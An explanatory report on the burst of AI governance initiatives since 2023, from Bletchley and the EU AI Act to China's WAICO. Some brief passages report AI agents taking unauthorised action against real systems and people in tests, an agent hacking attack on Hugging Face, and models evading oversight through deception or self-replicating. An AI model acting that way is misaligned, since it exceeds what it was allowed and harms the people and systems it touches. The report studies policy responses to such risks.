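# The rapid growth of AI safety initiatives and China's offer of a model for global AI governance

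## The first burst of initiatives, October to December 2023

An "AI safety initiative" is any public act by which a government or international body tries to reduce harm from artificial intelligence, from a statement of principles to a law with fines. Since late 2023 governments have produced these initiatives in quick bursts. China has taken part from the start and has also built its own programme, which Chinese officials present at home and abroad as a "China solution" to a problem all countries share. In July 2026 it founded an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

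The first burst began on 18 October 2023, when China's president, Xi Jinping, announced a set of principles for governing AI. It ended on 8 December, when negotiators in Brussels settled the main terms of the European Union's AI Act. Between those dates, the United Nations set up an advisory body, the American president issued an executive order, the G7 (a group of seven large industrial democracies) published a code of conduct, and Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in England. These six initiatives came in just over seven weeks, and almost all of them differ in legal character.

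### Kinds of instrument

Most of what governments produced in late 2023 was non-binding. A non-binding text states intentions, so a government that ignores one may face criticism from other governments but breaks no law. Binding rules create legal duties, which a regulator or court can usually enforce.

The loosest kind of instrument is a statement of principles. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, introduces its recommendations with the words "we would like to suggest". The recommendations are addressed to every country but are not binding, and the text contains no procedure for dealing with a country that disregards them.

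A summit declaration is a political promise among the governments that agree to it. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses diplomatic verbs such as "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and provides for no inspections or penalties. A government that did nothing to carry it out would have risked little more than embarrassment at the next summit.

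Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced what the government called the world's first AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, as Verdict reported. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, its job was to build the state's capacity to test AI for safety and to research the subject. Institutes of this kind do not set rules. No British statute at the time required companies to hand over models before release, so testing depended on their consent.

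National law binds companies and public bodies whether or not they agree with it. The best-known example is the AI Act, although strictly it is an EU regulation, which applies in all 27 member states. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release on the December 2023 deal, reports fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's global turnover for the worst infringements.

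A treaty binds states only after they ratify it, which often requires a parliament's approval. Signing shows that a state intends to join. Ratification can come long after signing, as it has with the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature on 5 September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. In September 2026 the EU was still the only party to have ratified, so the treaty was not in force.

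Until the convention takes effect, the general law of treaties requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out. Once it takes effect, its parties will meet in a conference to interpret it and follow how members carry it out, but the conference will not be a court and will have no power to impose sanctions. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is a treaty in form but for now mainly a signal in practice. A state can gain the reputation of having signed the first binding AI treaty well before the treaty requires much of the state.

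The last kind of instrument is a standing organisation, with members and a permanent staff who keep working between summits. WAICO is one, and so is the much older Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's founding convention binds its members, but much of its work on AI is advisory. At the G7's request, it developed the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* to monitor how companies apply the G7's code of conduct. The framework invites companies to report on how they manage risk, with no penalty for those that don't. The first round brought in 25 reports.

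### What had changed since ChatGPT

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that can converse on almost any subject, in November 2022. Until then most people had encountered AI inside other products, such as search engines and cameras. A year later anyone with a browser could try a general-purpose system. When the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, launched his advisory body, he spoke of an extraordinary year of chatbots, voice cloning and image generators, according to the United Nations' *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*. He also recalled watching himself give a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak.

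General-purpose systems also posed a problem that earlier rule-making had mostly avoided. A regulator can write rules for a program that sorts job applications because its purpose is clear, but a model that can write software, give medical information and draft propaganda has no single use to regulate, and its developers may not know everything it can do. The governments at Bletchley worried chiefly that the capabilities of the most advanced models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They also noted that investment was accelerating.

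The AI Act shows the shift well because it is older than ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council and EP reach agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), and its core is a ranking of AI systems by the danger of their use. By the time of the deal, the negotiators had added duties for general-purpose models, which Parliament had pressed for, with stricter ones for the most powerful. Parliament's press release attributes the addition to the wide range of tasks such systems can do and the quick growth in their abilities. ChatGPT helps to explain some of the law's contents, but not why the law exists.

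### Six initiatives in seven weeks

The table sets out the six in order. The last column gives their standing in December 2026.

| Date in 2023 | Initiative | Issuer | Legal force | Main risks named | Standing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October | Global AI Governance Initiative | China | None; suggestions to all countries | Disinformation, interference in other states, terrorist and criminal misuse, loss of human control | Stands; China's 2025 action plan builds on it |
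| 26 October | High-Level Advisory Body on AI | UN Secretary-General | None; recommendations only | Disinformation, bias, surveillance, fraud, widening inequality | Work complete; final report published |
| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | US president | Binding on federal agencies, with reporting duties for some companies | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control, fraud, discrimination | No longer in force since 20 January 2025 |
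| 30 October | Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 | Voluntary guidance for developers | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replicating models, threats to democratic values | Stands; the OECD collects reports |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit and declaration | 28 countries and the EU | None; political commitment | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Stands as a political text; New Zealand joined in 2024 |
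| 8 December | Political agreement on the AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Provisional; binding only after formal adoption | Threats to health, safety and fundamental rights; systemic risks from powerful models | In force as a regulation, with some duties postponed |

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting about China's overseas infrastructure programme (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent it to Guterres (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). In the initiative, China calls for safe and controllable AI, claims that all countries have equal rights to develop it, and backs discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern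 the technology.

Guterres launched his own advisory body three days after that letter. Its 39 members included technology executives, officials and academics, who served in a personal capacity, so their advice committed no government. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body* (2023) says their preliminary recommendations were due by the end of the year and their final ones by summer 2024. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed an international scientific panel, according to an update to BABL AI's *U.N. Launches AI Advisory Body* (2023). The UN now has such a panel, and its 40 members produced a first report for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026, as The Standard reported in *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

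President Joe Biden's executive order went into far more practical detail. According to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), it directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 actions. Much of this was work inside the government, such as writing guidelines for testing. Under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, the Secretary of Commerce also had 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines these as large, broadly capable models that pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by escaping human oversight through deception.

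Developers had to report their training activities and plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy to run the model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the department chose a better threshold, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired a very large computer cluster had to report its location and computing power.

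The order had legal force at once, but a later president could revoke it alone. Biden's successor, Donald Trump, did so on 20 January 2025, according to a statutory note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. A further order in the Federal Register (2025) instructed officials to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order.

The G7 leaders published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on the same day as Biden's order. They had begun the work at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, according to the National Law Review. The code's eleven actions include testing models before release, publishing their capabilities and limits, and guarding the weights. The risks it covers include models that copy themselves or train other models. The leaders offered the code as "voluntary guidance" for organisations to follow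 while governments worked out more lasting rules. They also promised monitoring tools, and the OECD's reporting framework followed in February 2025, after Biden's binding order had been revoked.

Two days after the code appeared, delegations met at Bletchley Park and issued a declaration on the first day of the summit. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to it (UK government, 2023), and New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the number of countries to 29. The declaration mainly concerns "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The governments said harm might come from deliberate misuse or from what they called issues of control, where a system does something its makers did not intend. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the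 risks and to develop national policies based on those risks, which could differ according to each country's circumstances and laws.

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration. Within a fortnight, China had issued its own text and signed one from a summit convened by a Western government. The two were compatible, since neither created a legal duty and both left room for national differences. The Chinese initiative also calls for testing according to levels of risk and for AI that always remains under human control, which are close to concerns in the Bletchley text. The texts differ more in emphasis. China's initiative includes an objection, absent from the declaration, to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI.

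The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, records an agreement among a smaller group on the second day. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with ten companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed that it was important for governments and developers to work together on safety testing. The statement lists neither China nor any Chinese company, and it does not show whether the hosts left China out or China chose to stay away. China was more involved in the summit's shared language than in its practical work on examining models.

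The EU's negotiators finished last, on the night of 8 December, after a final round that lasted 37 hours according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023). Their deal banned some uses, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and emotion recognition at work and in schools. Requirements for high-risk systems included an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models would have to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission. Before the deal could become law, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had to adopt the text formally, which they did in 2024.

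The Act has since come into effect in stages. Its first bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine the developers of those models since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and, for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, until August 2028. It also added a ninth prohibited practice, AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. That ban applies from December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

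## Why governments acted in quick succession

Political scientists call the spread of a rule or an idea from one government to others "policy diffusion". It can happen because governments learn from one another's experience, compete, pressure weaker states, or absorb norms that professionals carry across borders. Governments may also act at the same moment without influencing one another, because a single event has alarmed them all. Timing alone does not distinguish this from diffusion. According to *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists governments keep of their own AI systems, a cluster of similar documents is at best an exploratory sign of diffusion. Officials who face the same problem and share a small vocabulary will write similar things even without influencing one another.

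Governments' bursts of activity have six plausible causes: a shock that affected every government at once, a race to write rules that others will copy, imitation, the prestige of hosting or being first, pressure from companies and voters, and resentment at being left out. Each implies something about when governments would act and what they would write, and the record since 2023 is long enough to check these implications.

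### How large the bursts are

The OECD's public database of AI policies covers more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, according to the OECD's *Introducing GAIIN*. The database includes all kinds of AI policy, so the total is a poor guide to how worried governments are.

Governments published national AI strategies, which set out their plans for research, industry and regulation, at a steady pace from 2021 to 2025 rather than in a burst. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 states and found 95 published strategies by the end of 2025. The total was 49 at the end of 2020 and 68 at the end of 2022. If those counts are comparable, governments published nine or ten a year in 2021 and 2022 and nine a year from 2023 to 2025, so ChatGPT made no visible difference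 to the pace.

Legislatures are passing AI laws faster than they did a decade ago. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey, shows no AI laws on record in the G20 countries in 2016 and 11 new ones in 2025. Over the whole decade, the United States passed 25 and South Korea 17. American state legislatures passed 150 in 2025 alone, including 20 in California, up from fewer than ten in 2020. These counts give minor and major laws the same weight, and a large law with several AI provisions counts only once. Not all AI laws are safety measures. Montana's Right to Compute Act of April 2025, for example, protects people's right to use computing power against government restrictions.

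Governments acted in the closest succession when setting up AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States launched the first two in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following May, eight other countries and the EU pledged to create institutes, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

### A shared shock

News of a new AI capability or a serious accident reaches every capital within days. If such shocks cause the bursts of government action, we would expect governments to act soon after a shock, in no particular order, and to focus on the danger it exposed.

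The first burst only partly fits this explanation. ChatGPT came out almost eleven months earlier, which left reasonable time for drafting, and the governments at Bletchley did focus on general-purpose models. But the dangers named in the six initiatives varied widely, from interference in other states to biological weapons. Governments reacting to the same chatbot would probably have agreed more. The shock probably explains why ministers suddenly made time for AI, but it explains much less of what they wrote, least of all in the AI Act, whose core is older than ChatGPT.

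### The race to write the rules

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha described a second motive, economic competition, before ChatGPT existed. In *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, Smuha (2021) noted that many countries were openly competing to lead in AI. Customers avoid products they distrust, which slows adoption. Rules that make AI trustworthy and give companies legal certainty may therefore help an economy as well as protect people, and the first government to write good rules may gain an advantage over those that follow.

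Theories of regulatory competition go back to Charles Tiebout, who described towns that compete for residents through their local policies. For this competition to improve rules, governments must be free to set their own, know how well other governments' rules work and be able to change course quickly. Companies must be able to move cheaply, and one country's rules must not cause harm in another. Smuha doubted that these conditions hold for AI. Factories and data centres are expensive to move, and the EU's 27 member states cannot revise a law quickly. A country whose companies export tools for cyberattacks or election meddling may suffer none of the damage. Competition could then become a race to the bottom, in which governments protect people less to attract industry.

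The theory can therefore accommodate both strict and lax rules, which makes it hard to refute. Its firmest prediction is that officials will say they lead, and they had been saying so for years. Smuha quotes China's 2017 plan, which invoked the country's "first-mover advantage", the European Commission's ambition in 2018 to "lead the way in developing and using AI for good and for all", and the American aim in 2019 to "accelerate the nation's leadership in AI".

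British, American and EU leaders also sought or claimed a leading role in 2023. At London Tech Week in June, Rishi Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Biden wrote in his October order that the federal government should "lead the way to global societal, economic, and technological progress". After the AI Act deal in December, Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, called the EU "the very first continent to set clear rules for the use of AI".

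These were claims to different things. Sunak wanted Britain to be the venue, and despite the talk of regulation, he promised in October not to rush into it. Biden's order was partly about industry. Its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, is titled *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* and lists innovation, competition and leadership among the order's aims. Only Breton had a body of law that other countries could adopt, so his claim comes closest to the race Smuha had in mind.

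The EU had reason to hope that its AI Act would spread abroad. Its 2016 data-protection law, the GDPR, spread far beyond Europe, partly because companies followed it even where they had no duty to, and partly because countries with little regulatory capacity incorporated its provisions. Scholars call this the Brussels Effect. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), some of them speculated in 2024 that the AI Act would become the standard in much of the Western and developing world in the same way.

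Little of that has happened so far. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the privacy policies of companies offering large language models still use GDPR terms, but that only one provider, the French company Mistral, refers explicitly to the AI Act. This is a narrow test, since a privacy policy is not the first place to look for compliance with a law on AI safety. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader one. It examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Outside the EU, it found no binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models.

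They also report a dispute over whether the GDPR is a good guide. Companies that complied with it had to rebuild their data systems, after which they had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. A trained AI model, by contrast, can stay the same everywhere while the company writes fuller documentation for its European customers, so running two standards costs little. The counter-argument is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes safety measures in the model itself. Few companies would want to build a separate model for Europe, and if that is right, the code could still become a baseline for everyone who signs it.

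The EU has meanwhile postponed part of its AI Act. The Commission proposed simplifying the Act in November 2025, and legislators adopted the final text, with later deadlines for high-risk systems, on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, attributes the change to late technical standards, unclear governance and higher compliance costs than expected. Large laws often run into such problems, but a government whose main aim was to set the world's standard would be reluctant to postpone it.

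### Copying

Imitation leaves traces in the text. A government that copies should act after the one it copies, and reuse its definitions and thresholds.

American state laws are the best example. California's governor signed a law on the largest AI models, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York followed in December. Illinois legislators passed a bill on 27 May 2026, and *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that they modelled it on both laws. The bill covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (National Law Review, 2026). California uses the same computing threshold, which was also the main one in Biden's order, so the states kept it after Washington abandoned the order.

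This was more copying than learning in the strict sense. Illinois voted only eight months after California's law was signed, too soon to find out much about how that law worked. Illinois did change the design by requiring an independent audit every year, whereas New York requires only one, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify. Illinois legislators also had their own Brussels Effect in mind. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that lawmakers estimated the three states hold about 20% of the American population but 40% of the country's AI market, enough to create a national standard in practice.

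Elsewhere, governments have copied the topics of other countries' AI rules more readily than the duties. Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were binding law. Four in five of the bodies in charge had mandates older than general-purpose AI. A legislature can quickly copy another country's wording, but it has to enforce the rules through the regulators it already has.

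Faveri and Bhasin found a similar split in national strategies. Of the 74 they coded, 71 support national AI research and 68 support the ethical use of AI, while goals on human rights and public participation vary widely. Much of the similarity may come from international organisations and consultants supplying the same language to different ministries, rather than from governments watching each other. Inside the EU, some of it comes from legal obligation. Malta revised its strategy to fit the AI Act, and Italy's AI law of September 2025 serves the same purpose at national level.

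### The prestige of going first

A government can win attention by hosting a summit or by acting before anyone else. If governments were seeking attention, officials would probably time their announcements for an audience, choose texts they could finish quickly and often describe their actions as the first of their kind.

Much of the activity in 2023 looks like an effort to be first. Xi presented his principles at a forum China hosted two weeks before the British summit. Huang, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, argued in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that the timing helped China set the tone. Sunak announced his "world's first" institute six days before the summit at Bletchley. Four of the six initiatives from this period had no legal force, which made them quick to produce. Governments have continued to claim firsts. In February 2025 Britain presented itself as the first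 country to outlaw AI tools for making sexual images of children, and supporters of the Illinois law could point to the first annual audit requirement in the United States.

The desire for prestige is a good explanation for the exact day a government makes an announcement, but a poor one for measures that take effort, such as the reporting duties in Biden's order or the AI Act, which took more than two and a half years to negotiate. Nearly all politicians want credit for whatever they do, so a boast is weak evidence of why they did it.

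### Companies and voters

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue in *AI regulation* that scholars have overlooked how countries and companies use regulation strategically to protect their interests. Companies usually want fewer rules or, failing that, one predictable set, while voters want protection. Where these pressures matter, governments can be expected to follow domestic political calendars, exempt most firms, and soften their rules from one draft to the next.

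The White House softened its June 2026 order before Trump signed it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. The postponement came from concern that the order might hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days of access to a new model before its developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Companies also testify in Congress more than they used to. Industry's share of witnesses at hearings on AI rose from 13% in 2017 to 37% in 2025, while the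 total number of witnesses rose from 5 to 102, by Stanford HAI's count.

In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to compulsory audits because no national standards for them exist. Legislators kept the audits but moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. Similar state laws are easier for companies to follow than differing ones. OpenAI's representative had told a state senate committee that the company preferred federal rules, but that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel".

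The influence of voters is harder to trace. The Illinois bill passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, so it is unlikely that many legislators feared losing votes over it. Voters may have had a more direct influence on California's law on companion chatbots, programs that people treat as friends. Lawsuits after a widely reported teenage suicide brought new scrutiny of such products in August 2025, and the governor signed the law in October.

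### Being left out

Political scientists use the term "competitive regime creation" when dissatisfied states found a new institution to contest the rules of an existing one. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) apply it to China's new body in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. Most of them work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they wrote before the body was founded, so they are interpreting China's intentions. On this account, a state would be expected to respond to gatherings that exclude it, and both its complaint and its remedy would concern membership.

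China was complaining of exclusion before the Bletchley summit. In July 2023 its ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was trying to build "exclusive small clubs". Huang takes this as a reference to American limits on the sale of advanced chips. In August Xi proposed an AI study group within BRICS, a grouping of large emerging economies. The invitation to Bletchley did not settle China's complaint, which was as much about access to chips as about being included in international talks.

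Others share China's complaint. The founders of the Global Partnership on AI defined it in 2020 by their shared democratic values. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI treaty, but none were from Africa or South Asia. Five were Latin American and the others were wealthy OECD members. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), the EU's and the OECD's frameworks are gaining influence without most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

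However, to found a rival international organisation, an excluded state also needs money, diplomats and the ambition to make rules for others. China had all three. African governments had more reason than China to feel ignored, but several, including Ethiopia, Ghana and Nigeria, responded with domestic AI strategies, and many still have no strategy. More than half of the new national strategies of 2024 came from emerging economies.

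### Two plans in July 2025

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Three days later in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, presented the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*. Three days was too short for either government to draft its plan in response to the other's, and their existing schedules are enough to explain the timing. An order that Trump signed on 23 January had given officials 180 days to write a plan, which made it due on 22 July. China presented its plan at the annual conference where it usually makes such announcements.

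The rivalry shows more in the content of the plans than in their dates. *From innovation to deployment* (Wu, 2025) contrasts the American emphasis on innovation and semiconductors with the Chinese emphasis on using AI across the economy, and compares both with an EU plan of the same year about values and access to data. Each government wrote its plan around what it believed it was good at. This is the race to AI that Smuha began with, and the American plan shows little sign of a race to regulate.

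Governments also made other decisions on AI in July 2025. On 1 July the US Senate struck out a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and on 10 July the European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models. When governments are this busy with a subject, two large announcements will sometimes fall in the same week by chance. The national laws of 2025 differed from one another, as the action plans did. Japan's promotes research and use, South Korea's combines support for industry with safeguards, and Italy's follows the EU. Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, who co-chair Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*, wrote that governments had acted that year "but not in the same direction".

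### The burst of mid-2026

The next burst was larger. One way to test its causes is to ask when the work on each measure began.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | When the work began | Cause that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US executive order on early access to top models | By May 2026, after the launch of a new model in April | Shock, softened by company pressure |
| 29 June | EU delay of high-risk duties under the AI Act | November 2025 | Company pressure and late standards |
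| 6 July | Illinois law on the largest models | Spring 2026, from state laws of 2025 | Imitation |
| July | First UN global dialogue on AI governance | August 2025, when the General Assembly approved it | Schedule |
| 16 July | Agreement founding WAICO | July 2025, when Li Qiang proposed it | Being left out, with prestige |
| 26 July | Russian AI law, in force from 1 September | Not established | Not established |

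Three of the six had been under way since 2025, and procedure largely determined their dates. The Russian law, No. 243-FZ, came ten days after Russia signed the WAICO agreement, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). The timing alone does not establish a connection between the two.

The American order is the only measure in the table that a shock explains well. In April Anthropic launched Mythos, a model that the company considered too powerful a cyberweapon for public release. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Brisbois, identifies new frontier models as the catalyst for a president who had consistently resisted such measures. The order's content supports this explanation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation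 and Security*, the text of the order, directs officials to build classified tests of models' cyber abilities and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to qualify. Most of the rest concerns defending government computers and repairing software flaws. Biden's order also covered biological weapons and discrimination, whereas this one deals almost entirely with the danger that Mythos had highlighted.

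On 1 June, the day before Trump signed his AI order, the European Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The Commission and the Trump administration have opposite views of regulation, but both wanted to examine the model within weeks of its launch, which makes this a strong example of governments reacting to a shared shock.

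### Whether incidents came before the rules

Mythos was a warning about what a model could do. Reports of actual harm and misbehaviour are separate evidence, and they are increasing. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%, as Schwab and colleagues report. They treat the figures as a sign of a trend and not as a full picture, since the database includes only what people notice and submit. The rise in incidents was not enough to bring tighter rules in Washington, which deregulated in 2025.

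The most striking disclosures of 2026 came too late to cause the measures of June and early July. In July OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute published accounts of AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten rounds of testing. By then Trump had signed his order, the Illinois legislature had voted, and governments had been preparing WAICO and the UN dialogue for about a year.

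In Illinois, events before the signing gave legislators a reason to vote for the bill but had little influence on its substance. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, argued that the harms were not theoretical. WTOP News reports that he cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and the use of AI to attack a municipal water utility. He also alluded to Mythos. The bill's duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents came from California and New York laws signed in 2025.

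One arrangement did follow an incident in 2026. After OpenAI's agents carried out a hacking attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, American and Chinese officials agreed to set up an "incident line" for AI emergencies. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they wanted to agree on the main dangers, and his first example was "uncontrollable agents", the Arizona Daily Star reported. It was an agreement to talk and placed no duties on companies. So far, incidents have done more to build support for measures already in preparation than to prompt new ones.

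### The reversals of 2025

Several governments reversed some of their 2023 measures. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and three days later he signed one meant to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. He argued that safety requirements slowed American companies down. He repeated the argument in the June 2026 order, where he took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of his predecessor.

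At a summit in Paris in February 2025, sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain declined. US Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government found the text too vague on global governance and too thin on national security. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network of such bodies has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

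The prestige theory does not easily explain these reversals. Britain had staked more of its reputation on AI safety than any other government, yet within sixteen months of the Bletchley summit it had declined to sign the Paris summit declaration and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. If prestige was the motive, Britain must have had more to gain by 2025 from looking friendly to industry and close to Washington than from being the home of AI safety.

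They also weaken the idea that governments were learning from experience. Biden's reporting rule had produced no public record of failure when Trump removed it, and it ended because the president had changed. A government that learned from experience would keep what works, even under a new name. This partly happened in Britain, where the renamed institute went on testing models and published the nineteen events of 2026.

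The shock theory holds in a weaker form. Models grew more capable throughout 2025 while Washington loosened its rules, so new capabilities do not produce regulation by themselves. Yet in 2026 a single model led the same president, reluctantly, to bring back government testing before release. His executive order creates no licence and requires no company to take part. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all, saying such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

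Smuha's theory of a regulatory race fits the reversals best, mainly because it allows for a race to the bottom. This is only limited support for the theory, since it would have fitted a year of strict new laws equally well. It also doesn't account for the American states, which moved the other way. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to curb state AI laws, and in the same month New York's governor signed a state AI law. Seven months later, when Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed his own state's law, he said Congress and the president should have passed something similar and blamed their failure on "special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation".

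## What the overlapping initiatives add up to

Nobody designed the set of institutions that these bursts of activity left behind. Together they form what political scientists call a "regime complex", a group of overlapping institutions that govern the same subject without any having authority over the others. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in a 2004 study of the rules on plant genetic resources, which farming, trade and environmental bodies all had a claim to govern. On AI, Britain belongs to the G7 and the OECD, has signed the Council of Europe's convention and hosted the Bletchley summit. If two of these commitments conflicted, no court or council could decide which took priority.

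*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) described AI governance as already a regime complex, and one young enough for researchers to watch it form from the beginning. Geith, who co-wrote that paper, mapped international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024 in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*. The study compares their scale (roughly, how many there are), diversity (how much they differ in kind), density (how far they overlap) and hierarchy (whether any can overrule another).

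In a fuller study published in 2025, Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions. Guey and colleagues summarise the findings as no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and little division of labour. When many bodies do much the same work, a government with a large foreign ministry can follow them all, but one with a small ministry has to choose among them.

### Who is outside

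*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body, looked at a sample of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none. Those 118 are about three in five of the UN's 193 members, and most belong to the Global South, a loose label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

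Both numbers depend on the sample. It included a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, so no state outside the G7 could have belonged to all seven. The advisory body left out the UN's own texts, including a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. All 193 of UNESCO's members at the time adopted that recommendation, and including it would have reduced the 118 to almost zero. The 118 is therefore a count of states that took no part when mostly wealthy governments wrote their principles, not of states that had never agreed to any text about AI.

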